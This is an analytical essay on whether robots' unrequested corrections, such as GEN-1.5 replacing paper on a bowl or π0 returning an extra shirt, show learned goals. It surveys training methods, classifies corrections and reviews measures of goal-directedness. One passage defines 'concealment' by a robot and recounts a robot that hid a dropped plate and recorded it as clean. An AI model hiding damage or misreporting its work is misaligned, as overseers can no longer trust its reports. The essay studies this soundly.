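# Unrequested corrective actions as evidence about a learned policy's goals

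## A robot that puts the paper back: the question and its background

An unrequested corrective action is one in which a trained robot or software agent reverses or repairs an unwanted change without being instructed or asked to. For example, a household robot might stand a cup back up after knocking it over, or a coding agent might revert a stray edit to a file unrelated to its task. Such actions look purposeful, but whether we can conclude that the system is pursuing a goal depends on how it came to act this way.

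A case from August 2026 shows the difficulty. The robotics company Generalist describes it in *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, a report on its latest model. The company's engineers took a model already trained on a very large collection of recorded physical work and adjusted it slightly using five minutes of demonstrations of a person putting a block into a bowl. They then gave the robot a bowl covered with a sheet of paper. The robot took the paper off and put the block in. Sometimes it would then "place the paper back on top of the bowl".

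The robot had to remove the paper to put the block in. Putting the paper back did not serve the task, because the block was already where the demonstrations had shown it should go, and the robot could have stopped.

According to Generalist, the five minutes of demonstrations contained no paper, and its engineers used them for only one gradient step, a single small adjustment of the network's parameters in the direction that reduces its error on a batch of examples. Even ten such steps changed the parameters by less than 0.15% on new tasks. The robot's last action therefore almost certainly came from the earlier, much larger round of training. The company says that, to the best of its knowledge, that round contained "no such task in this setting". This rules out recordings of people putting blocks into paper-covered bowls, but recordings of people at work in homes and warehouses very probably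 include many boxes, jars and pots that someone opens, fills and closes again.

The model takes in the last 30 seconds of video along with its other sensor readings. If the whole episode fits into that window, the model's inputs still include images of the covered bowl when the robot reaches for the paper a second time. The model could therefore be steering back towards the arrangement in those earlier images. It could also be reacting only to the latest image, which shows a loose sheet of paper near a bowl with something in it.

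Generalist says only that the robot "sometimes" returned the paper. The report gives no rate or number of runs, and does not describe what happened to the paper in the other runs. This is a serious gap, because returning the paper in half of the attempts would call for an explanation, but if it happened once in several hundred, the arm may just have kept moving after the block was in and left the paper on the bowl by luck.

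Suppose, though, that the behaviour is reasonably common. Does it show that the model represents a goal, which for now means an outcome that the system represents internally and uses to choose its actions? If so, the goal might be to leave everything except the block as it was, to have the bowl covered whatever it looked like at the start, or to have a neat table. Another observation in the same report lends some support to the neat table. Models that had learned only to place a single block into a single bowl sometimes began sorting blocks by colour, which doesn't put anything back the way it was.

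### How a robot learns what to do

A policy is the rule that maps what a robot observes to what it does next. In classical robotics, engineers build this rule by hand out of separate modules for perception, planning and control. In robot learning, as Cadene, Aliberts and colleagues explain in *LeRobot* (2026), a single trained network takes over the whole job. The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) describes such a policy as a conditional probability distribution, which one can write as

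$$p(a_{t+1:t+k} \mid o_t, l)$$

Here $o_t$ is the current observation, $l$ is an optional instruction in words, and $a_{t+1:t+k}$ is the sequence of the next $k$ actions. The definition includes no goal, so it covers both a network that represents a desired outcome and works towards it and one that amounts to an enormous collection of reactions.

There are two main ways of training a policy. Behaviour cloning starts from demonstrations, which are recordings of what a person (or a robot under a person's control) observed and did at each moment. The network learns to predict the demonstrator's action from the demonstrator's observation. *HyperVLA* (2025), a paper on making robot models run faster, writes out a simple version of the error that training reduces:

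$$L_{\rm BC} = (\hat{a}_t - a_t)^2$$

where $a_t$ is the action that the demonstrator took and $\hat{a}_t$ is the one that the policy predicted. If the person moved a gripper two centimetres to the left and the policy predicted three, the error is one. The formula has no term for whether the block landed in the bowl. It also has no term for the state of the table afterwards. If demonstrators usually close what they have opened, then a network that predicts the closing movement gets a lower error than one that does not, and this is all the pressure towards closing things that behaviour cloning supplies.

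Reinforcement learning works from a reward instead. The system acts, receives a number $r_t$ at each step, and training changes the policy so as to increase the expected total. Written out term by term, the total that Cadene and colleagues define is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\, r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots + \gamma^T r_T \,\right]$$

The symbol $\pi$ stands for the policy, $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ for the average over the runs of behaviour it produces, and $\gamma$ for a discount factor, usually a little below one, that makes later rewards count for less. Whether returning the paper increases the robot's reward depends on what the designer chooses to reward. If the robot earns a point only for a block in the bowl, returning the paper adds nothing. A designer may also subtract points for side effects, which are changes to the world that the task did not call for. A sheet of paper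 left lying on the table is one such change, so putting it back can then increase the robot's reward.

Developers usually train large robot models in stages. They pretrain the network on a large, varied dataset to give it general abilities, then fine-tune it on a smaller, cleaner one to adapt it to a particular robot or task. Many of these systems are vision-language-action models. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (Kawaharazuka, Oh and colleagues, 2025) defines these as systems that require camera images and a natural-language instruction as inputs and directly generate control commands. Most developers start with a network already trained on images and text from the web, then train it by imitation on robot data. Some add a final round of reinforcement learning, with task success or failure as the reward.

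GEN-1.5 resembles these systems, since it takes in video and language and outputs movements, but Generalist rejects the label for its models. The company reports in *beyond world models* (2026) that it trained about 99% of the parameters of GEN-1, the predecessor of GEN-1.5, from scratch. This is relevant to why the robot put the paper back, because a network trained almost entirely on physical work has had much less opportunity than one first trained on web text to learn from text that people put things back where they found them. It is unclear how far this applies to GEN-1.5. As the Chinese technology outlet GeekPark (极客公园) points out in *Gen1.5 模型带来重要进展* (2026), Generalist has not published the corresponding share for the newer model or a full account of its training.

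A situation is off-distribution when it is unlike the situations in the training data. A policy can do very well on familiar data and then fail badly off-distribution, because the familiar data did not distinguish between the rule its designers wanted and some simpler rule. *What Training Robot Policies Taught Me About Emergent Capabilities and Control*, an engineering student's account of training a humanoid robot for household chores, describes an example. The policy relied on the robot's joint positions and predicted that the current movement would continue. This produced a low error on recordings held back from training, but when the policy controlled the robot, the robot mostly jittered in place because the policy had never learned how to start a movement. The team fixed this by hiding the joint positions during part of the training, which forced the policy to use the camera images.

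### Three explanations

With these terms in hand, the candidate explanations for the returned paper are fairly easy to state.

- **A represented goal.** The network contains a representation of some outcome, such as the table as it looked at the start, and it selects actions that lead there.
- **Patterns copied from demonstrations.** People in the training data tend to put covers back after opening things, and the policy reproduces this sequence when a scene looks enough like theirs.
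- **A training objective that pays for undoing.** The reward favoured policies that reversed their own changes, whether or not anyone intended this.

Generalist's published material fits the second explanation well. In its essay *physical commonsense*, the company says its handheld recording devices capture people's reflexes, small corrections and recoveries as they happen. GeekPark reports that Jim Fan, who leads robotics research at Nvidia, thinks GEN-1.5's recoveries may come from such recordings, because if nobody edits out the fumbles, the model learns from the whole sequence of slip, correction and continuation. A similar case supports this explanation. In The Peterman Post, a robotics researcher recalls watching a robot in late 2024 take out two shirts at once, put them on the table, disentangle them, put one back and start folding the other. The researcher says nobody watching had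 expected this, but with some detective work one could later trace it to a piece of the training data.

The student's account also gives some evidence on the other side. It describes a model that backed up, changed its angle and tried again after a failed grasp, although no demonstration contained such a retry. If that is right, policies trained by imitation can produce corrections that were not demonstrated as a whole. This would not establish that the policy represented a goal. A robot that has just missed an object and backed away is in much the same position as one that has not yet tried, and the demonstrations contain many examples of what to do from there. The system also performed poorly, with a final score of 1.78% in its competition, so this example is weak evidence.

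The third explanation has the least support in this case. Generalist reports GEN-1.5's pretraining progress as error in predicting the next action, which suggests imitation, and says it used no additional objectives to encourage improvisation. However, it listed reinforcement learning among the training methods for GEN-1, released four months earlier. Training on a reward probably did not contribute to GEN-1.5's behavior, but it is hard to rule out without a full description of how the model was made.

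These three explanations can all be true. Copying and reward explain why training produced the behaviour, while a represented goal is a claim about what the network now contains. The people in the recordings had goals, and one good way to predict what a person will do next is to represent what that person is trying to bring about. Behaviour cloning might therefore build a goal representation because doing so lowers the prediction error. Reinforcement learning might do the same, or it might strengthen a reflex that happens to collect the reward. The more useful question is whether returning the paper requires a goal representation or whether a learned reaction to certain kinds of scene would be enough.

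### Why the answer matters

People seem to trust machines more when they correct their own mistakes. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026), a paper on how people respond to robot failures, cites an experiment in which robots that fixed their own mistakes without asking permission restored trust better than robots that waited for approval or did not react. It also cites a finding that users trusted a robot more if it attempted even an imperfect repair than if it did nothing. Apologies appear to help less. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), researchers measured people's trust before and after a scripted failure, and again after the robot apologised. The apology greatly improved how participants felt about communicating with the robot, but did less for their belief in its competence. The more pessimistic participants gave the most weight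 to seeing the robot correct something.

These experiments deal with robots that made mistakes at their tasks, which is slightly different from a robot putting a sheet of paper back on a bowl. But an onlooker probably draws much the same inference, and expects a robot that puts the paper back to put other things back too.

Whether they are right depends on what explains the behaviour. If the policy represents the earlier state of the room and acts to restore it, the behaviour should extend to a cloth, a chair the robot had to move, or a drawer it opened to look for something. If the policy has copied people closing containers, it would probably close lids and boxes but leave the chair in the middle of the floor. If the policy was rewarded for undoing changes, its behaviour depends heavily on how the designers measured those changes. A measure based on camera images, for example, could miss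 a spill behind the sofa. All of these policies would look equally considerate in a demonstration with a bowl and a sheet of paper. Trust based on that demonstration is justified only as far as the behaviour extends to off-distribution situations, which an owner is least likely to have checked.

Even if the behaviour does extend, that isn't always good. Generalist says of GEN-1 that improvised acts such as "reorganizing misplaced items" can be a strength but at times a liability, because what counts as success depends on the user. Someone who has a second block to put in wants the bowl left open. A robot that has only learned a habit of covering things may or may not get in the way, but one whose policy aims at the original arrangement could cover the bowl again every time that person uncovers it.

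## Which actions count as unrequested corrections

An action counts as an unrequested correction only if it reverses or repairs something that changed for the worse during the robot's run and nobody asked for it. Robotics companies tend to group such actions with retries, clever grasps and other "improvisation", and several of their published examples are not corrections.

Suppose a feature of the scene, such as the position of a cup, has value $x_0$ before the change, $x_1$ after the change and $x_2$ after the robot's action. In a reversal, the robot brings the feature back to where it was, so $x_2 \approx x_0$. In a repair, $x_2$ can differ from $x_0$ as long as the action removes what was wrong. For example, a person who spills coffee grounds wipes them up and throws them away rather than putting them back in the machine.

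Here, whether a change is unwanted depends on what the people involved want. If it depended on the goals of the robot's policy, we would have to know those goals before classifying its behaviour, and the classification would be useless as evidence about them.

### Was there a change to correct?

The change has to happen during the run. Almost any arrangement of objects differs from some earlier one, so the condition would otherwise exclude almost nothing. The colour sorting that Generalist observed in GEN-1.5 does not meet this condition, because the company does not report that anyone mixed up the blocks during the run.

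A robot's action can count as an unrequested correction even if the robot didn't cause the change it corrects. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think* (2025), Sergey Levine, a co-founder of the robotics company Physical Intelligence, says that when people dropped something else on the table in front of a laundry-folding robot, "it just picks it up and puts it back". This counts as a correction if the item was unwanted there. Recording who made the change is still useful, because a policy that clears up only after itself has to distinguish its own effects from other people's, which a policy that removes any stray object doesn't need to do. It is also useful because a person who puts something on the table may want it to stay there.

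Corrections made before any harm occurs are harder to classify. Generalist reports that GEN-1 reaches for falling objects and that GEN-1.5 can correct its mistakes "sometimes before they occur". Catching a falling object counts as a correction because it reverses a change that has already begun, even though nothing has broken yet. Moving a cup away from the edge of a table before anything touches it is prevention and doesn't count. We draw this distinction because an observer can see that an object has slipped but can only guess that a cup would have fallen.

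### Did anybody ask?

An action can look unrequested even when a person asked for it. In The Peterman Post's *Sergey Levine*, Levine describes a robot that made espresso for 13 hours, sometimes spilled the coffee grounds, and wiped them up with a cloth. A person updated the robot's instructions about every five minutes, and those instructions included the cleaning. Levine adds that Physical Intelligence is working on a second, higher-level policy to issue such commands. If that policy told the robot to clean up, the cleaning would count as unrequested because no person had asked for it. But to explain it, we would have to look at the network that issued the command rather than the one that moved the arm.

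Sometimes the instruction leaves out a correction that the developers consider part of the task. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of Physical Intelligence's newer model on taking out the rubbish. The robot received a coarse instruction such as "take out the trash", but two of the twelve points were for returning the bin to the cupboard under the sink and one was for closing the cupboard door. In another test, the robot had to find an object in a drawer and earned a point for closing the drawer again. These actions return things to their earlier state, but they count as requested because the developers defined the task to include them.

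Corrections made under general standing instructions are harder to classify. "Leave the kitchen as you found it" asks for restoration, but "Be careful" does not obviously do so. One test is whether a person who left out the action would have failed to follow the instruction. Someone who was told to be careful and knocks over a cup has already failed, whether or not they stand it up again. The correction is therefore still unrequested, but it is weaker evidence than it would be without the instruction, because being told to be careful may make considerate behaviour more likely in general.

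Some robots receive something like a standing instruction on every run. People scored π0.7's training recordings from 1 to 5 for quality and marked the segments that contained mistakes, and the model was trained with these labels as part of its input. When Ai and colleagues run the robot, they always set the quality to 5 and the mistake label to "false". If the scorers marked down recordings that ended with clutter on the table, these settings amount to a request for a clear table, even when the instruction mentions only a shirt.

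### Four kinds of correction

Suppose a robot arm knocks over a cup and then stands it up again. This example is hypothetical because in the closest reported case, a robot picked up a fallen shopping bag that it needed for its task. Standing the cup up could be any of four kinds of action.

If the robot has been told to fill the cup, standing it up is **task repair**, because the robot cannot fill the cup while it is on its side.

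If the robot was told to fetch a plate from behind the cup, it does not need the cup for the task. Standing the cup up then counts as **restoration** if the cup was upright at the start.

**Tidying** means putting things into a typical arrangement, $x^*$, however they were arranged before. Cups usually stand upright, so tidying and restoration normally look the same. They differ when the starting arrangement was unusual. If the owner had left the cup upside down to dry, restoration would put it upside down again ($x_2 = x_0$), while tidying would stand it upright ($x_2 = x^*$).

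**Concealment** is undoing a change in order to hide it. Suppose the cup cracked when it fell, and the robot stands it up with the crack facing the wall. Calling this concealment implies that the policy's actions depend on what a person is likely to notice, which is a strong claim. We would expect such a robot to behave differently if the owner had watched the cup fall.

Levine told The Peterman Post about two robot mistakes that look somewhat like concealment. Neither is a correction, because neither robot undid anything. One robot was washing plates and keeping a written record of which ones it had cleaned. It dropped a plate on the floor, drove its base over the plate, where nobody could see it, and recorded it as clean. Another robot, told to put away some utensils, could not open the drawer and put them in the oven instead. Levine compares these mistakes to what a child might do. Ordinary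 errors would explain both. The plate may have been in the robot's path, and the oven is a container with a door, right next to the drawer where the utensils belonged.

### The robot that lifted two shirts

The best report of a robot returning something extra comes from Physical Intelligence's work on laundry. Levine told Patel that a robot accidentally took two T-shirts out of a bin and started folding one of them. The other got in the way, so the robot picked it up and threw it back in the bin. The team had not known it would do this. They then tried to reproduce the behaviour, and Levine says "it does that every time". This evidence is informal, but most companies report less about such behaviour.

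In the version Levine gave The Peterman Post, described in the previous section, the robot put one shirt back before it started folding. Levine may be describing two incidents or remembering one in two ways. The difference between the versions matters because the robot has a task-related reason to move a shirt that has already interfered with the folding, but not one lying harmlessly to one side.

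There are at least three ways to understand what the robot did.

The extra shirt may spoil the fold, because a gripper that closes on cloth from two shirts will not produce a neat result. Removing it would then be part of the folding task, and Levine's remark that the shirt got in the way supports this reading. However, the robot could have pushed the shirt to the far side of the table, so putting it back in the bin went further than the fold required.

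The extra shirt may also belong in the bin. *π0* (2024), the technical paper on the company's first general-purpose model, defines the laundry task as taking a crumpled item out of a bin, folding it and placing it on a stack of folded items. Under the scoring rules that Ai and colleagues later published, success means folding and stacking "a single" item from the basket, and the rules don't cover an extra item. Returning the shirt is then either restoration, since it was in the bin a moment earlier, or tidying, since unfolded laundry usually stays in the bin. Handing the robot an extra shirt from the back of a chair would help distinguish the two, because a robot restoring the earlier arrangement would put the shirt back on the chair rather than in the bin.

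The last possibility is that the training data contains very few scenes with two shirts on the table. People who demonstrate folding usually have one shirt in front of them, and those who pick up two by accident probably put one back before continuing. A policy that has learned from a few such moments would return the extra shirt whether or not it was in the way. Levine's comment that the team could later trace the behaviour to some piece of training data fits this explanation well but does not rule out the others.

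In the interview, Patel observes that the model seems to have only about one second of context, and Levine defends the choice without disputing the figure. The equations in *π0* likewise make the robot's next movements depend only on the current observation. If the laundry robot worked this way, by the time it reached for the extra shirt, its inputs no longer included any image of that shirt in the bin. It could not have compared the table with how it had looked before, so it would have had to rely on what it had learned in training about where such shirts go.

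The action is still restoration because the shirt ended up where it had been. But that label describes only what happened to the shirt, and doesn't imply that the policy kept track of its earlier position. The same applies to the items that people dropped on the table. Levine says the robot "puts it back", but if the robot put an item from someone's pocket in the laundry bin, the action was tidying rather than restoration.

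Newer models receive more information about the past. π0.7 can take in up to six earlier images from each camera, spaced one second apart, and GEN-1.5 has 30 seconds of video. These models could at least compare the current scene with an earlier one, which is one reason GEN-1.5's returned sheet of paper is a more interesting case than the shirt.

### The reported cases

The table classifies the other main cases that the companies and their visitors have described. "Task step" means the action was an ordinary part of the job and did not correct anything.

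| Reported by | What the robot did | Kind | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist (GEN-0) | Caught a slipping washer, then nudged it into a foam slot | Task repair | The washer had to go into the slot |
| Generalist (GEN-0) | Folded in a cardboard tray with another finger before inserting a flap | Task repair | The robot had to close the box |
| Generalist (GEN-0) | Nudged a small container away from the wall of a bin to make room for its fingers | Task step | Nothing had gone wrong |
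| Generalist (GEN-1) | Regrasped a washer after a bump | Task repair | The washer was part of the kit |
| Generalist (GEN-1) | Shook a bag to seat an object | Task step or task repair | Depends on whether the object had shifted |
| Generalist (GEN-1) | Reorganised misplaced items | Task repair or tidying | Depends on whether the task needed them in place |
| Generalist (GEN-1) | Reached for falling objects | Task repair or restoration | Depends on whether the task needed the object |
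| Generalist (GEN-1.5) | Used its other hand to remove a Lego brick stuck to its fingertips | Task repair | The hand was of little use until the brick came off |
| Generalist (GEN-1.5) | Sorted blocks by colour or category | Tidying, but not a correction | No reported change during the run |
| Patel | Turned a pair of shorts the right way out after Patel had turned them inside out | Task repair | The robot had to fold them correctly |
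| Patel | Stood up a shopping bag that had tipped over during packing | Task repair | The robot was putting things into the bag |

Most of the genuine corrections here are task repair. *What Training Robot Policies Taught Me About Emergent Capabilities and Control* reports retries after failed grasps, and Physical Intelligence's announcement *π0* (2024) describes recoveries when people interfered with a robot's laundry. Both are also task repair. Companies choose which clips to publish, so we can learn little from these examples about how common each kind of correction is in practice.

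The clearest example is GEN-1's handling of a washer while assembling kits of car parts. Sometimes a bump left the washer badly placed in the robot's grip. The robot might then set the washer down and pick it up again, push it partway into a slit to change its grip, or use its other hand. This flexibility is impressive and may be evidence of how the policy handles the task, but it doesn't show whether the policy is sensitive to anything outside the task.

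"Reorganizing misplaced items" is the hardest entry to classify, because Generalist mentions it only in passing. If the items were car parts in the wrong compartments of a kit, moving them was task repair. If they were tools lying on the bench, it was tidying. It would be restoration only if the robot returned them to where they had been earlier in the run.

Shaking rubbish off plates is a task step that could be mistaken for an unrequested correction. π0 did this while following an instruction to clear a table, which meant putting rubbish in one bin and dishes in another. The rubbish was on the plates from the start, so the robot was not reversing an unwanted change. Physical Intelligence presented the shaking as one of several "emergent strategies", but the paper *π0* also says the robot must pick up the plate, shake its contents into the garbage, then put the plate in the dish bin.

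"Emergent" and "unrequested" are therefore separate properties. In the companies' usage, a behaviour is emergent if nobody deliberately trained the model to produce it. It is unrequested if nobody asked for it on this occasion. A robot can follow an explicit instruction in an emergent way, and it can also make an unrequested correction that appeared hundreds of times in its training data.

It is also hard to establish that a behaviour was absent from the training data. When π0.7 made a reasonable attempt at using an air fryer, its developers looked for the source of this ability. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) reports that "after a lot of searching" they found two of their own recordings of a robot closing an air fryer, plus some relevant material in a public dataset. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that related skills may be present under a different label or as an incidental part of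 another task. A label such as "fold the shirt", for example, would not describe an incidental action like putting back an extra object. Levine similarly says of the shopping bag that nobody had told the operators to collect such data, but that someone had surely picked up a fallen bag at some point.

### Why restoration is more informative

All three explanations from the previous section predict task repair. A policy that represents the outcome of its task should still try to bring it about after a slip. A policy that copies people should also recover, because people who drop a part usually pick it up and carry on. And if training rewards success, it rewards any recovery that leads to success. Seeing a robot pick up a dropped washer therefore does little to help us choose among these explanations.

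Restoration is different because the task can succeed without it. If a robot returns an object that it no longer needs, something other than task success must account for the action. In such cases, the three explanations make different predictions about new objects and unusual starting arrangements, so experiments can help distinguish them. Restoration alone does not show that the policy has a goal, and the shirt example suggests that a policy with almost no memory can produce it.

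Tidying is less useful for this purpose than it looks. A robot that puts everything in its usual place will often reverse recent changes by accident, because most things were in their usual place before the changes. To find out whether the robot is restoring or tidying, an experimenter has to start it in a room where things have deliberately been put out of place.

### When the user did not want the correction

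The features that make these actions informative also make them risky. If a correction is not part of the task, the developers may never have checked whether users want it. Generalist's warning that GEN-1's improvisation can be a liability applies to these corrections. The company adds that success depends partly on what the robot "should not do", and it aims to get better at steering its models towards the behaviour users want.

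A customer who asks a robot to put one block in one bowl may have arranged the remaining blocks on purpose. If the robot also sorts those blocks by colour, it destroys the arrangement while appearing helpful. Similarly, a robot that clears stray items from a table could remove something its owner had just put there.

An explicit instruction may not be enough to prevent this. Ai and colleagues tested several models on a reversed version of table clearing, telling the robot to put the dishes in the rubbish bin and the rubbish in the dish bin. The company's earlier models struggled, while π0.7 did much better. According to Ai and colleagues, a model whose training data always shows the same behaviour in a given scene will often ignore the instruction and copy the data. The earlier models' failures suggest that a learned sense of where things belong can override the user's request.

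## What it means for a policy to have a goal

A robot that keeps putting dishes in the dish bin after someone has told it to put them in the rubbish seems to have a goal of its own. That claim can mean at least three things, and each needs different evidence.

The weakest claim, *convergence*, is that the behaviour regularly ends in a certain state, such as a covered bowl. *Adaptation* is the claim that if circumstances changed, the behaviour would change in a way that still reached that state. For example, if the paper had slid to the far side of the table, the robot would reach for it there, and if its right hand were full, it would use its left. *Representation* is the claim that some internal state stands for the outcome and that the policy uses it to choose actions that lead to that outcome.

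Nothing in a ball represents the bottom of a bowl, yet the ball converges there from any release point inside the bowl. It also returns after a push from any side, which looks a little like adaptation. But if someone glues a ridge across the slope, the ball stops behind it, even when a short detour would lead to the bottom.

A thermostat set to 20 degrees keeps the room near 20 and runs the heating for longer when someone opens a window. Unlike the ball, it has a part that represents the outcome, the setting on its dial. If someone turns the dial to 23, the same mechanism brings the room to 23. A thermostat therefore meets a minimal version of the representation claim, although it adapts to very little. If an engineer replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would keep cooling a cold room.

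A complete lookup table could adapt perfectly without representing a goal. Imagine a list of every sequence of observations a robot could receive, with an action next to each. If somebody filled in the actions by copying a very capable planner that aims for a covered bowl, the robot would take every detour the planner would take, but no entry would represent the covered bowl. To make the robot aim for an uncovered bowl instead, somebody would have to rewrite the entries one by one.

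Nobody could build such a table for a real robot. A camera with only 100 black-or-white pixels can produce $2^{100}$ different images, or about $10^{30}$, even before we count sequences of images. A trained network has to store far less than that. One way is to represent outcomes, and another is to store reactions to common kinds of scene. A network that stored reactions would behave like one with a goal until somebody tested it on an uncommon scene.

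### Fixed ends and varying means

In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), William James treats adaptation as the mark of a goal by comparing iron filings with Romeo. Filings fly towards a magnet, but if a card covers its poles, they press against the card and never go round it. If a wall separates Romeo from Juliet, he climbs it or finds another way to reach her. "With the lover it is the end which is fixed", James writes, while the path can vary indefinitely.

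Generalist cites James in its announcement of GEN-1, and the robot's three ways of regrasping a badly held washer fit this test quite well. But the company describes only one way in which GEN-1.5 put back the paper on the bowl, so we don't know whether the robot would have found another.

One of James's examples is a corrective action. If an experimenter puts acid on the right knee of a headless frog, the right foot wipes it off. If the experimenter then amputates that foot, the frog often wipes the knee with its left foot instead. Two nineteenth-century writers, Pflüger and Lewes, took this as evidence of purpose. They argued that a mere mechanism would not switch feet, just as a trigger that fires one barrel of a shotgun does not fire the other when the first is empty. James reports their argument without endorsing it, and adds that sometimes the frog just moves the stump through the air.

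Two reflexes could also explain the frog's behaviour, one to wipe with the nearer foot and one to wipe with the other if the irritation continues. Two means to the same end are therefore weak evidence of a goal. The evidence gets stronger with more kinds of means, particularly if some are new to the animal or robot, because each one would take another reflex to explain.

In the 1940s, engineers began to build machines that seemed to pass tests like James's. According to Andrew Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that predicted the paths of enemy aircraft. The project failed, but it led Wiener to think about purpose in terms of feedback. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) calls behaviour "teleological" when the remaining distance from a goal controls it. A torpedo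 that homes in on its target qualifies because it keeps correcting its course to reduce the error, while a clock doesn't because its orderly movement has no final condition to reach.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" also describes a snake that strikes at a frog so quickly that nothing it sees after the strike begins could alter the movement. Many robot policies combine feedback with this kind of uncorrected movement, since they carry out a short sequence of actions before looking again. If someone slides the bowl sideways while the robot is carrying the paper and the arm follows, feedback is guiding the movement. But a policy that has copied people covering containers must also track the container, or it would miss. Feedback therefore shows that the robot is steering the paper towards the bowl, but not why it picked up the paper.

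### Goals as a way of predicting behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971) examines systems whose behaviour we can explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to them. *Dennett’s Ark*, which reviews his later work for the London Review of Books, describes three "stances" that an observer can take. We predict the weather from the laws of physics, and a computer's behaviour from what its designers built it to do. To predict an organism's behaviour, we usually ask what a rational creature with its beliefs and goals would do. Dennett thinks this third approach, the intentional stance, is sometimes appropriate even for a thermostat.

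Many people find this too permissive. If a thermostat can want the room to be warm, we learn very little about a robot from being told that it wants the bowl covered. Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, suggests a stricter requirement called the unity condition. An animal looks for food in many ways and in response to many different sensory inputs, and probably no single chemical or mechanical explanation covers all these behaviours and nothing else. They share the goal of getting food. A thermostat fails the condition because one simple mechanism explains everything it does.

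The condition is useful for robots. If a robot covers bowls, closes drawers and pushes chairs back, and no single learned reaction could produce all of these, "it puts things back" explains something that a list of reactions would not. So far, companies have reported such behaviours one at a time and from different models.

Dennett's *True Believers* (1981) also describes a deeper disagreement about what such ascriptions mean. Realists think that having a belief is like having a virus, an objective internal fact that observers can guess at more or less reliably. Interpretationists, as Dennett calls the opposing side, think it is more like having style or talent. The claim that a policy contains a goal representation is realist. Convergence and adaptation are compatible with either view.

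### Formal measures

Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn Dennett's idea into a calculation. They describe a system either as a device, which maps inputs to outputs, or as an agent, which acts almost optimally for some goal. Starting with equal odds, the probability that the system is an agent is

$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}$$

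where $M_g$ is the probability that the agent descriptions together give to the observed actions, and $M_d$ is the same for the device descriptions.

One experiment compared agent and device descriptions of a simulated triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device could react only to its last move and the square in front of it. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, its moves were more than 900 times as probable under the agent descriptions as under the device descriptions. A triangle that only turned when it met a wall was classified as a device.

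The result also depends on which goals the observer considers. In one run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then switched to another. Describing the triangle as a device fitted this better than describing it as an agent with a single fixed goal, but describing it as an agent that could change goals fitted much better than either. Similarly, if a robot puts a block in a bowl and then goes back for a sheet of paper, the second half of its behaviour looks aimless to an observer who considers only the goal "block in the bowl".

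Orseau and colleagues look only at what a system actually does. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) objects that this approach can mistake luck for purpose, as with a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. It defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently.

In their example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, and ice makes the mouse slip the wrong way a quarter of the time. Choosing right gets the cheese with probability $0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.7$, and choosing left gets it with probability 0.3. If an experimenter moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and the mouse has a chance to learn this, the mouse should switch to choosing left. It should also switch if the ice becomes so slippery that it usually slides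 the wrong way.

The same approach can separate ends from means. Suppose the experimenter stops the mouse's position from affecting whether it gets the cheese. A mouse that cares only about cheese will stop adapting to the ice, while one that cares about being in the right-hand square for its own sake will continue.

By this definition, most trained policies are not agents, because after training stops they cannot adapt when their actions start to have different effects. Kenton and colleagues say that the training process is the agent instead, since it would have produced a different policy if actions had different effects. This fits the idea that simple systems get much of their apparent purpose from whatever made them. The conclusion is less clear for robots, because a model that takes in 30 seconds of video could in principle detect that the paper keeps sliding off and try something else,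 even though its parameters are fixed.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. It measures how much better we can predict a policy $\pi$ by supposing that it pursues a goal than by guessing at random:

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi' \in \Pi_U} \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{D} \left(\log \pi'(D \mid \mathrm{Pa}_D) - \log \frac{1}{|\mathrm{dom}(D)|}\right)\right]$$

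Here $U$ is a utility function, which scores each outcome by how well it satisfies the proposed goal. Each $D$ is a decision, $\mathrm{Pa}_D$ is the information available when the policy makes it, and $|\mathrm{dom}(D)|$ is the number of options. The set $\Pi_U$ contains models of how a system pursuing $U$ might behave. For every level of success at $U$, it includes the most random policy that achieves that level, because this adds the fewest assumptions beyond the goal itself.

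Suppose a robot has moved an object and can either return it or leave it. Let $U$ be $+1$ if the robot returns the object and $-1$ if it does not. The models in $\Pi_U$ then have the form

$$\pi_\beta(\text{return}) = \frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta} + e^{-\beta}}$$

where a larger $\beta$ means a more consistent pursuit of the goal. If the robot returns the object in 90% of episodes, the best-fitting model has $\beta = \ln 3 \approx 1.10$, which gives a probability of exactly 0.9. The score is

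$$0.9 \ln 0.9 + 0.1 \ln 0.1 - \ln 0.5 \approx -0.325 + 0.693 \approx 0.37$$

Scores are in nats, which are like bits but use natural logarithms. A robot that always returned the object would score 0.69, and one that tossed a coin would score 0. A score of 0.37 means that, over ten typical episodes, the robot's choices are about 40 times as probable under the goal-based model as under coin-tossing.

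A lookup table with the single line "if the object is out of place, return it with probability 0.9" also scores 0.37, because the formula contains only the probabilities with which a policy acts, not how it arrives at them. A high MEG score is therefore evidence that a robot doesn't return the object by chance, but chance is not a serious explanation of why robots put things back. The score doesn't distinguish a represented goal from a habit.

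Oddly, a robot that returns the object in only 10% of episodes also scores 0.37, because consistently avoiding an outcome is as predictable as consistently pursuing it. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could fix this by giving such policies a negative score.

The score also depends on the number of options. A robot arm could leave a sheet of paper in many places, so treating the paper's return to its original place as one of two equally likely results greatly underestimates how surprising it is. With 100 possible resting places, a robot that chose the original one 90% of the time and spread the rest evenly would score about 3.8 nats. But if we allow goals that concern the robot's own movements, every deterministic policy gets the highest possible score, because we can always say its goal was to make exactly those movements.

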